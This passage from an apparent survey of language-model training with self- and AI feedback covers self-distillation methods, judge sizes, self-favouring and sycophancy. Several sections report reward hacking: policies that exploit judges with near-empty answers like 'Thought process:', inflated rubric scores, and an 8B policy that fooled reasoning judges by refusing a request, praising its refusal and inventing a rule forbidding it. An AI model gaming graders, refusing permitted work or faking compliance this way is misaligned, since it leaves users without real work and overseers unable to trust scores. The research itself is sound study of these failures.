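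The findings are compatible if wrong votes mostly cancel at first, letting accuracy rise, while a small shared bias grows and later dominates in models that are still undecided on many problems. Hwang and colleagues' result for questions trained together fits this account. Testing it would require tracking the shared part of one language model's errors from its first gains until its collapse, which none of these studies did.

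## Self-distillation from feedback

Self-distillation can train a model on error messages, test results and worked examples, which carry information that the model's own votes and confidence lack. The model has to turn this feedback into a training signal itself, so the method depends on how well the model learns from material in its prompt. In some experiments, small models gained less from self-distillation than from simpler methods, although they often improved. To judge how well self-distillation will work, it is more useful to measure how much the feedback raises a model's accuracy before training than to look at its parameter count.

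### One token-level update

The student writes an answer from the question alone. The teacher, which is the same model with the feedback in its prompt, then reads the answer and gives its own probability for every possible next token at each position. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the method that Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, token *v* at position *t* has the advantage

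$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where *x* is the question, *f* is the feedback and *y<sub><t</sub>* is the part of the answer before that position. The top line is the teacher's probability and the bottom line is the student's.

In the earlier example of the function that should have left out *n*, the student wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. Suppose that after `range(1, n` the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.90 and the closing bracket 0.08. The teacher, which has "Don't include n" in its context, gives them 0.20 and 0.75. The plus sign has an advantage of −1.5 and the bracket +2.2, so training moves probability from the plus sign to the bracket. At the function's name the student and teacher agree, so the advantage is close to zero and almost nothing changes. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise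 they could move towards the student's and no longer reflect the feedback.

GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so one bad line makes the whole program less probable. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also learn from error messages when every attempt fails. Both the content of the feedback and the use of separate advantages for each token seem to help. When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, it still beat GRPO, but by less.

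The teacher shares the student's weights, which can destabilise training, as can also happen when a policy judges itself. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, Qwen3-8B reached at best 36.1% on a set of programming problems, and training eventually diverged. The model reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its starting weights, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two teachers that changed slowly.

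*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses worked examples instead of error messages. In its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher sees an expert's answer to the question and an instruction to answer in its own way. SDFT changes the model less than ordinary fine-tuning does, because it corrects the student's own text instead of making the student imitate the expert's. It can also pass on the teacher's odd habits. Some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when their prompt contained no text.

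### Evidence from outside the model

SDPO gives a model outside evidence about its answer, whereas a model that grades its own answer has only its own beliefs to go on. In the programming experiments, the feedback came from running the code. A typical message reported a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. When the only feedback was a grade, SDPO showed the teacher one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question, but something outside the model still had to identify the attempt as successful. Because the model has to interpret evidence about its answer but not decide whether the answer is right, it could be a useful teacher even if it judges answers poorly.

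Feedback can also add knowledge, which sharpening cannot. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B could not answer any of Shenfeld and colleagues' questions about natural disasters in 2025. After SDFT, it got every detail right on 89% of them, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On science, medical and tool-use tasks, SDFT also raised pass@k at every *k* up to 128, so it did more than make the model's usual answers more frequent.

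Self-distillation from feedback requires in-context learning, the ability to use material in the prompt without changing the weights. If the model ignores the feedback, teacher and student give the same probabilities and every advantage is zero. If it misreads the feedback, the student learns the misreading. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this ability on a task that requires the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 42% of requests without a worked example and on 100% with one. The example contained the right call, so a high score was unsurprising, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning sound in all of them.

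### Results at different sizes

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions, while Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on programming problems.

| Method | Model | Result against the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| SDFT | Qwen2.5 3B | Behind |
| SDFT | Qwen2.5 7B | 4 points ahead |
| SDFT | Qwen2.5 14B | 7 points ahead |
| SDPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Behind |
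| SDPO | Qwen2.5 7B | Ahead |
| SDPO | Qwen3 0.6B | Slightly ahead |
| SDPO | Qwen3 8B | 7.6 points ahead |

Hübotter and colleagues also report a tie at a third Qwen2.5 size, listed as 8B. Qwen2.5 has no 8B model, so they may have meant 3B.

Larger models did better within each family, which both groups attribute to stronger in-context learning, but no single minimum size applies across families. SDPO performed about as well as GRPO in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, but worse than GRPO in a Qwen2.5 model with more than twice as many. A mixture of 90% GRPO's advantage and 10% SDPO's worked better than SDPO alone for the smallest Qwen3 model, but slightly worse for the stronger models. Giving a weak teacher a small weight may therefore still help.

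The programming gains may not carry over fully to new problems. The model was apparently trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with half of the tests held back. On science and tool-use tasks with separate test questions, 7- and 8-billion-parameter models averaged about 70% with SDPO and 67% with GRPO.

SDFT improved the 3B model, even if the model learned more from copying expert answers directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, applied SDFT to the same model that Shenfeld and colleagues used, and its accuracy rose from 32% to 51% on tool use and from 31% to 54% on science questions. The model's guidance was evidently useful, so Shenfeld and colleagues go too far in concluding that it learned too little from its prompt to give meaningful guidance.

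### Measuring the gap before training

He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, looked for a way to predict the gain without training. They measured an untrained model's accuracy on programming problems with and without feedback in its prompt. The difference is the gap between student and self-teacher, which plays a similar part here to the generation-verification gap in filtering. They then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for 50 steps each. In percentage points, the results lie close to the line

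$$\text{gain} \approx 1.51 \times \text{gap} - 1.6$$

with an *R*² of 0.98, which means that the line accounts for 98% of the variation between the four models. A gap of 10 points predicts a gain of about 13.5, and a gap of zero predicts roughly no gain. The gain can exceed the gap because the teacher improves during training. The slope also depends on the researchers' settings, since they sampled answers more randomly when measuring the gap than when measuring the gain.

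Developers can use the gap to tell whether a particular kind of feedback helps a particular model, which they can't do with a parameter count. Measuring the gap only requires running the model twice on questions with a known score. When the researchers kept the model fixed at Qwen3-8B and tried six kinds of prompt, from general programming advice to a correct solution with error messages, the gains again increased with the gap, with a slope of 1.49. A developer could measure the gap for several kinds of feedback and train with the best.

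However, the slope differs between model families. For Olmo-3-7B it was only 0.66, so the same gap predicted less than half the gain. The published p-value implies that this line was fitted to three points, and the line for model size was fitted to four. The researchers also left out their runs with a 14B model, which were inconclusive and may have needed different training settings.

Some of Hübotter and colleagues' results fit the law badly. They showed Qwen3-8B's teacher either a correct solution the model had found itself, or that solution plus the failed program's output. The teacher's accuracy before training was almost the same in both cases, at 42.4% and 42.5%, so the law predicts equal gains. But the student reached 42.6% in the first case and 48.3% in the second. The output evidently helped the teacher locate mistakes in ways that its accuracy did not show.

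A teacher can also be useful when it cannot solve the problem. On 15 of 19 very difficult programming questions, the teacher still scored zero after seeing feedback on one attempt. The researchers trained the model on each question separately, using the feedback from its failures. On the nine hardest questions, this model found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for the untrained model. The teacher only has to improve some of the tokens, so learning can start before the first right answer. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only nine questions, and the untrained model was faster on average on four of them.

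### Borrowing a larger teacher

If a small model cannot make good use of examples, a larger one might teach it how. Liu, Chen and colleagues try this in two stages. First, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B are both given the question and a worked example, and the 3B model learns to match the 7B model's probabilities. Then the 3B model becomes its own teacher and trains with standard SDFT.

| Training of the 3B model | Tool use | Science |
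|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| SDFT alone | 50.5% | 54.2% |
| 7B teacher, then SDFT | 67.0% | 63.1% |

The researchers credit the improvement to better in-context learning, but they did not measure that ability after the first stage or report the accuracy of a model that stopped there. The 3B model may simply have learned the tasks from the 7B model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which takes less compute, also came close to the two-stage method. In another experiment in the same paper, it brought a 3B model that had already trained on science questions to 65% on tool use, getting only two fewer of the 97 test questions right.

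*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-distillation with an outside teacher at four sizes of Qwen2.5. The models answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The self-teacher received the search queries from five attempts at a question, each labelled correct or incorrect, and the student learned to match the self-teacher's probabilities for the words of each query. The outside teacher was a 72B model that broke questions into smaller ones to produce training data. The table gives the gains in points over a method that learned only from final answers. At 7B and 14B, it uses the better of two self-distilled versions.

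| Size | Self-distillation | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +2.5 | +3.7 |
| 3B | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| 7B | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| 14B | +0.9 | −0.5 |

The outside teacher helped most at 1.5B and not at all from 7B upwards. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small model benefits more from a strong teacher because it is worse at interpreting its own hindsight, and that a fixed teacher helps less as the student approaches its level. The two methods also differed in how the students were trained, since the 72B model's student learned by imitating finished examples and the others by reinforcement learning.

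Self-distillation helped the smallest model most here, whereas the gains from SDFT and SDPO grew with model size. One possible reason is that a list of searches marked correct or incorrect is easier to use than an error message. GRPO also still provided most of the training signal, so a poor teacher could do little damage. The 14B model more often succeeded on all five attempts, which left the teacher with no failures to compare.

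### When feedback added nothing

Ma and colleagues also tested their method with degraded feedback. Their 3B model averaged 42.8% accuracy with the full method and 40.5% when it learned only from final answers. Assigning the correct and incorrect labels at random eliminated the whole benefit, reducing accuracy to 40.5%. Removing the labels reduced it to 41.4%.

Giving the teacher too much information was no better than giving it false information. When the teacher could also see the documents from later searches and the reasoning that followed, accuracy fell to 39.8%. Those documents often contained the answer, so the teacher had little need to search, and the student learned to skip searches that it still needed. When the teacher saw only the documents from the current search, accuracy was 39.4%. A large gap between student and teacher is therefore a poor sign if the feedback reveals the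 answer.

These last two scores are about one point below the method without self-distillation, and repeated runs varied by almost as much, so the spoiled feedback may have had no effect. Training with it was still no worse than leaving the same model untrained, since the best untrained method scored 27.0%.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that came without any reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. Part of SDFT's lead therefore came from the harm done by ordinary fine-tuning, so such a lead can overstate how much a model has learned. A model can also improve while still trailing one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

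Self-distillation can still reduce a model's ability outside the training task. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in one part of each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and then trained the damaged model on science questions with SDFT. Its science score rose from 33.7% to 43.4%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.1% to 57.7%.

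## When another model gives the feedback

A policy that judges its own answers badly can still learn from a better judge, so a minimum model size for self-feedback doesn't apply to AI feedback in general. The judge matters most, but a stronger policy needs a better judge. In preference training, judges of very different sizes have given similar results. In longer reinforcement learning, however, policies have learned to exploit judges that scored well on ordinary tests, and using larger or stronger judges has often only delayed the exploitation or made it harder to see.

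### Pairing judges and policies of different sizes

Song and colleagues had four Qwen-2 models judge one another's answers to GSM8K questions. The table shows how many points of accuracy each policy gained when the judge reasoned, scored the answers from 1 to 10 and kept the high-scoring ones.

| Policy (accuracy) | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (26.2%) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
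| 1.5B (48.8%) | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B (76.4%) | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B (81.7%) | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Along each row only the judge changes, so the rising gains reflect better judging.

The gains from the 72B judge shrink as the policy grows, partly because a stronger policy has fewer errors to remove. But the judge also reduced the error rate by a smaller proportion: about 29% for the 0.5B policy, 22% for the 7B policy and 12% for its own answers. A judge that accepted right and wrong answers at fixed rates would have reduced it by a larger proportion as accuracy rose. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to a stronger policy's errors being harder to detect. Another possible reason is that strong models tend to get a question either right every time or wrong every time, which leaves the filter no mix of right and wrong answers to choose from.

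These results suggest that the capability threshold applies mainly to the judge. The 1.5B judge helped every policy, including one 48 times its size, while the 0.5B judge helped almost none. The difference in size between judge and policy cannot be all that matters, because it is zero in self-judging, yet the gain there ranged from 0.6 to 2.8 points. The policy still affected whether the 0.5B judge did harm or just failed to help.

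Both trends have exceptions. When the judges used the probability of the word "Correct" instead of a score, the 0.5B judge added 4.9 points to the 7B policy, slightly more than the 7B model gained from judging itself. With the same 0.5B judge, the 72B policy lost 4.1 points. Among Llama-2 models, the 70B judge's scores helped the 13B policy slightly more than the 7B policy.

### Exchanging worked solutions

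When the feedback is a complete solution, its effect depends much more on which model is stronger. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with each seeing the other's working in its prompt.

| Model and help | Before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 with Mistral's working | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% |
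| Mistral with Llama 3.2's working | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% |

Mistral's working helped Llama fix some of its errors. But Llama had only 81 wrong answers, so even fixing all of them would not have made up for the 114 right answers that became wrong.

Neither model simply copied the other. Llama ended far above Mistral's original accuracy, and Mistral ended slightly above Llama's, so Mistral must have solved at least seven problems that Llama had got wrong on its own.

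The prompt had no instruction for either model to check the working it received, so the experiment measures how far a model follows a solution in its prompt. Llama might have done better with an instruction to look for mistakes first.

### How large does the labelling model need to be?

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a labelling model usually supplies the comparisons that train the reward model. This model can be larger than the policy being trained. For example, GPT-4o did the labelling in the Llama 3 8B replication of Constitutional AI.

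In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) measured how the labeller's size affected its agreement with human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. As labeller, the largest version agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of pairs, a medium one on 73.8%, and the smallest on 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

The trained policies differed much less. People preferred the policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time with the largest labeller and 68% with the smallest, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a reward model trained on many comparisons can average out random mistakes. Small labellers were also more likely to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The researchers reduced this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.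 But in a separate comparison of two policies, the one trained on labels that agreed better with people was better.

The smallest model worked even better when it scored the policy's answers directly, with no reward model in between, and the win rate over the starting model rose to 74%. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because a reward model becomes "stale" as the trained policy's answers grow less like the starting policy's answers, which the reward model learned from. On a second task, giving helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

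Newer studies report good results from much smaller labellers, but these had first learned from human preferences. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a policy with 1.3 billion parameters on labels from each of four models, ranging in size from OPT-125M to GPT-4. The four sets of labels gave nearly the same results, and OPT-125M's were sometimes better than GPT-4's. However, GPT-4 was only prompted, while the other three had been trained on human comparisons. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training a labeller for its task helps than that size is unimportant.

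Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, also gave more weight to pairs on which a small labeller was confident. If the labeller scores the preferred answer *s<sub>w</sub>* and the other *s<sub>l</sub>*, the pair's weight in training is

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

where σ is the same squeezing function as in DPO. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a difference of 0.1 gives only 0.05. With a labeller trained on 20% of the human labels, the policy did better than one trained by ordinary DPO on all of them. However, Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured success with a reward model, which may share some of the labeller's preferences.

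The answers in a preference pair can also come from a weak model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested this on reasoning. Training a model with DPO improved it about as much with pairs written by a 7B model as with pairs written by DeepSeek-R1, but fine-tuning it on only the 7B model's preferred answers made it worse.

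### Judges that accept near-empty answers

The preference pairs in these experiments were mostly fixed before training. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers and can find some that the judge wrongly accepts. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

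The researchers then gave ten such responses, including a single colon and a blank space, to a range of judges. The table shows the average share that each judge accepted on GSM8K and the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement).

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 0.80 |
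| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.90 |

Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer near-empty answers. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted the fewest, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's. Acceptance rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

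Asking the judge to reason did not reliably help either. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned and took a majority vote over five verdicts, its acceptance rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the correct answer, worked much better and cut the 72B model's rate to zero on the same problems. This suits mathematics, but in other subjects the judge often needs to see the question.

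Master-RM-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Zhao and colleagues trained to resist the trick. They added 20,000 opening sentences from longer answers, all labelled as incorrect, to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. The model learned to reject near-empty responses that were not in its training data, so fixing this weakness does not require a larger judge. However, the tests cover one kind of exploit, and a policy might find another.

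### Weak and strong judges in longer training

Open-ended answers are harder to protect because there is no single correct answer to compare them with. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

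Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 90.4% and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%, so size alone did not determine agreement.

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while quality stopped improving. In medicine, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check 25 steps earlier, rising from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

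With the strong judge, the share of wrongly credited medical criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

The strong judge still did not prevent reward hacking, because the policy could exploit the rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded what an answer contained, and little of it penalised errors or padding. A better judge applied this incomplete rubric more faithfully, which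 roughly halved the loss of overall quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a better judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's scores rose almost to the end of training, so they could not be used to detect the problem in the same way.

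### Reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. The "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, whose scores stood in for true quality. It also supplied the training labels for smaller Qwen3 judges, which the study then used to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

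Every judge that scored immediately, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. The policies earned almost the maximum reward from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to deceive the gold judge too. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which made the problem seem solved, but the researchers discovered the deception when they read the answers. When asked for an essay on good habits, one policy refused, wrote a marker announcing the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and invented a rule that forbade the request.

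The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this 8B policy's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The trick still worked when the gold judge's instructions were changed to describe it. The reward had therefore stopped tracking the quality of the answers, and none of these judges' scores revealed this. This also weakens other experiments that rely on stronger models to measure quality, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues, although their panel did detect a decline.

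### Why agreement is a poor guide

Judges that agreed with the gold judge to almost the same degree on ordinary answers produced very different results in training. The table gives the agreement between Liu and colleagues' judges and the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate score with rubric | 89.7 | Fell |
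| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from gold judge | 85.9 | Rose through deception |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from gold judge | 89.3 | Rose through deception |

Agreement is averaged over a test set, so it can miss a rare error that training then amplifies by reinforcing high-reward answers. An answer consisting of "Thought process:" might occur once in 10,000 samples. A test of 1,000 answers would probably contain none, so a judge that always accepted it could still get a perfect score. During training, each accepted example makes the next one more likely. Similarly, training with majority-vote rewards can end with a policy that answers 0 to everything.

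A judge that scores worse on a static test can still be better for training. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that marks answers against a checklist. It was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, but it trained better policies.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show what to measure instead. A policy can exploit a flaw only if it produces the faulty answer and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the flaw's exposure:

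$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

where *N* is the number of answers per step. With 256 answers, a phrase that makes up 2% of them and is acceptable to the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A phrase ten times rarer earns less than half a reward, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges that had the correct answers. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. Judges that were more accurate on ordinary answers tended to be exploited more. One 1.5B judge scored 97.9% on such answers and was exploited in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from scored 93.3% and was exploited in one.

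Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a near-empty answer may be the only one in its group that earns a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. This suggests that a weak policy, for which more problems are hard, may need a judge that is harder to fool. For ordinary errors, Song and colleagues' results suggest the opposite.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the near-empty answers in the policy's earlier training, because the policy almost never produced them naturally. Without this planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps, so a flawed judge can appear safe in a short run. The smallest judge, xVerify-0.5B-I, which was built specifically to compare answers with a reference, was the hardest to fool. It accepted each planted phrase on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

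## Self-favouring and sycophancy

Language models tend to overrate their own answers, and this bias grows when a model uses its own scores to revise or select answers. Larger models seem somewhat less prone to it. Sycophancy towards users, however, rises with model size in some tests and falls in others. Training on AI-generated preferences raised sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter model and mostly lowered it in an 8-billion-parameter one. The behaviour rewarded by the training data explains this difference better than model size does.

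### Three failures that look alike

"Sycophancy" often covers several behaviours. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses it for any case in which a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. For feedback training, it helps to separate three failures. A judge favours itself if it scores the bakery answer of 31 higher when its own model wrote it than when another model made the same mistake. A model is sycophantic towards a user if it changes its answer from 7 to 31 because the user prefers 31. A policy flatters its judge if it adds "I have checked this twice" because the judge gives higher scores to answers with that sentence, whatever the user thinks.

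Training could turn one of these biases into another. When judge and policy share weights, the judge may give higher scores to phrasing that the policy already tends to use. Training then makes that phrasing more common, and the policy becomes sycophantic towards its judge. If the judge also gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, the policy becomes sycophantic towards users too. This policy is the judge in the next round, and a model that defers to confident users may also defer to answers that contain claims of their own correctness.

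To test this chain, researchers could train one model in three separate runs on questions in which the user states a wrong opinion. The model would judge its own answers in the first run, a different judge of equal accuracy would grade them in the second, and the model would judge them without seeing the user's opinion in the third. Researchers would measure all three failures before and after each run. If sycophancy rose only when the judge could see the opinion, the judge's preference for agreement would be the likely cause. If it rose only when the model judged itself, shared weights would be the cause. Repeating the runs at several model sizes would test for a capability threshold. No published study seems to have done this, so the evidence covers only individual links in the chain.

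### Why an even bonus is harmless

Suppose a judge gives answer *i* the score *q<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*, where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the score it deserves and *b<sub>i</sub>* is a bonus. If every answer gets the same bonus, GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean, and DPO ignores it because only the order of the two answers matters. An uneven bonus can reverse a pair. This happens when

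$$b_l - b_w > q_w - q_l$$

where *w* is the better answer and *l* the worse one. Say a working that ends in 7 deserves 8 out of 10 and one that ends in 31 deserves 5. A bonus of 2 for both leaves the right answer 3 points ahead. A bonus of 4 for the wrong one alone, perhaps because it is in the judge's own style, puts it ahead by 9 to 8, and training then reinforces the mistake.

Even a uniform bonus can do harm if scores have a ceiling. With a bonus of 5, both answers would reach 10 and their scores would no longer distinguish them. A uniform bonus also lets more wrong answers pass a fixed cut-off.

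Song and colleagues found that models of every size tested most often gave their own answers 10 out of 10. For most models, a stricter cut-off increased the gain from filtering, so the scores below 10 were still informative. The largest models answered most questions correctly, so their 10s were often deserved, but those of Qwen-1.5 0.5B rarely were. Song and colleagues call this pattern self-bias, but a judge that was equally generous to every model's answers would also produce it.

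The paper *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence of an uneven scoring bonus. GPT-4 and Gemini at first scored another system's translations too low. Each model then reworded the translations in its own style. The reworded versions scored lower on an automatic measure of quality, but the models judged them to be better.

Self-preference is justified when a model's answer is better than the alternatives, which *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found was often the case in more capable models. Harmful self-preference remained in cases where a model preferred its own answer even though it was objectively wrong.

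### Scores that rise without quality

Xu and colleagues also tracked self-favouring over repeated revision. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, scored their translations on a scale from −25 to 0 (perfect), and revised them up to ten times. A model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the existing translation.

One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but left the errors about the rats. GPT-4 then gave the translation a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

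A human rater checked samples of the Yoruba translations from three models. The table shows by how many points each model overrated its own work.

| Model | First translation | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores did not measurably improve in any of the three. The text did become more fluent by an automatic measure, and the fluency may have helped mislead the judges.

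Some of this growth comes from the rule for keeping revisions. If a judge's scores contain random errors, a revision that it happens to overrate is more likely to be kept, so even a judge with no average bias would overrate the final versions. The same thing happens when a model picks the answer it scores highest from a larger sample, as self-rewarding methods do. Llama-2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average, and the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9.

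Larger models may be less prone to overrating their own output. In the Yoruba test, overrating levelled off after the fifth round for Llama-2 70B but kept growing for the 7B and 13B versions, though this result covers only one model family and one language. On a different task, writing a text that used about 30 given words, GPT-4 overrated its early drafts more than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 used every word in about 40% of its first drafts, compared with about 2% for GPT-3.5, and it had trouble noticing the few words it had left out. Overrating therefore depends on how easy a model's errors are to notice as well as on how strong the model is.

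Better feedback removed much of the problem. When Xu and colleagues used an outside scorer with access to a reference translation, quality improved in all three models. The scorer's feedback gave only the location, type and severity of each error. With this feedback, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice, which suggests that its earlier failure was mainly one of judgement.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar divergence in essay editing. The same model acted as author and judge, revising each of 23 college application essays five times. Three people rated every version using the same scoring guide as the model. GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation.

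When GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so poor judgment alone does not explain the divergence. The divergence also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the scoring guide in the same way. If so, a developer can reduce the problem by giving the judge a prompt that omits the earlier conversation. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but the human ratings of its later essays rose too.

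Evidence on model size from other kinds of judging is mixed. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), superficial cues misled larger judges less often than smaller ones when the judges wrote out their verdicts, but size made little difference among judges trained to give only a score. Wang and colleagues call biased self-rewarding particularly problematic in small models, but their Llama results, described earlier, do not compare small models with larger ones.

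### Does sycophancy rise or fall with size?

In the best-known early result on sycophancy and model size, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models more often agreed with opinions that users had stated in the prompt. This suggests that sycophancy isn't a small-model failure, which should become rarer as models grow. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that large models in that study already did this before any training on human feedback, and that the training neither increased nor removed the tendency. A 2023 study of Google's PaLM models also found that sycophancy grew with scale, but a rerun of one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy.

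Newer tests mostly use facts. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer. The prompt contained a false claim, such as a user's guess or an expert's opinion. A model's lead, *S*<sub>0</sub>, is the logarithm of the true answer's probability minus that of the false one, before anyone makes the claim. The claim changes the lead by Δ*S*, and the model gives way if

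$$-\Delta S > S_0$$

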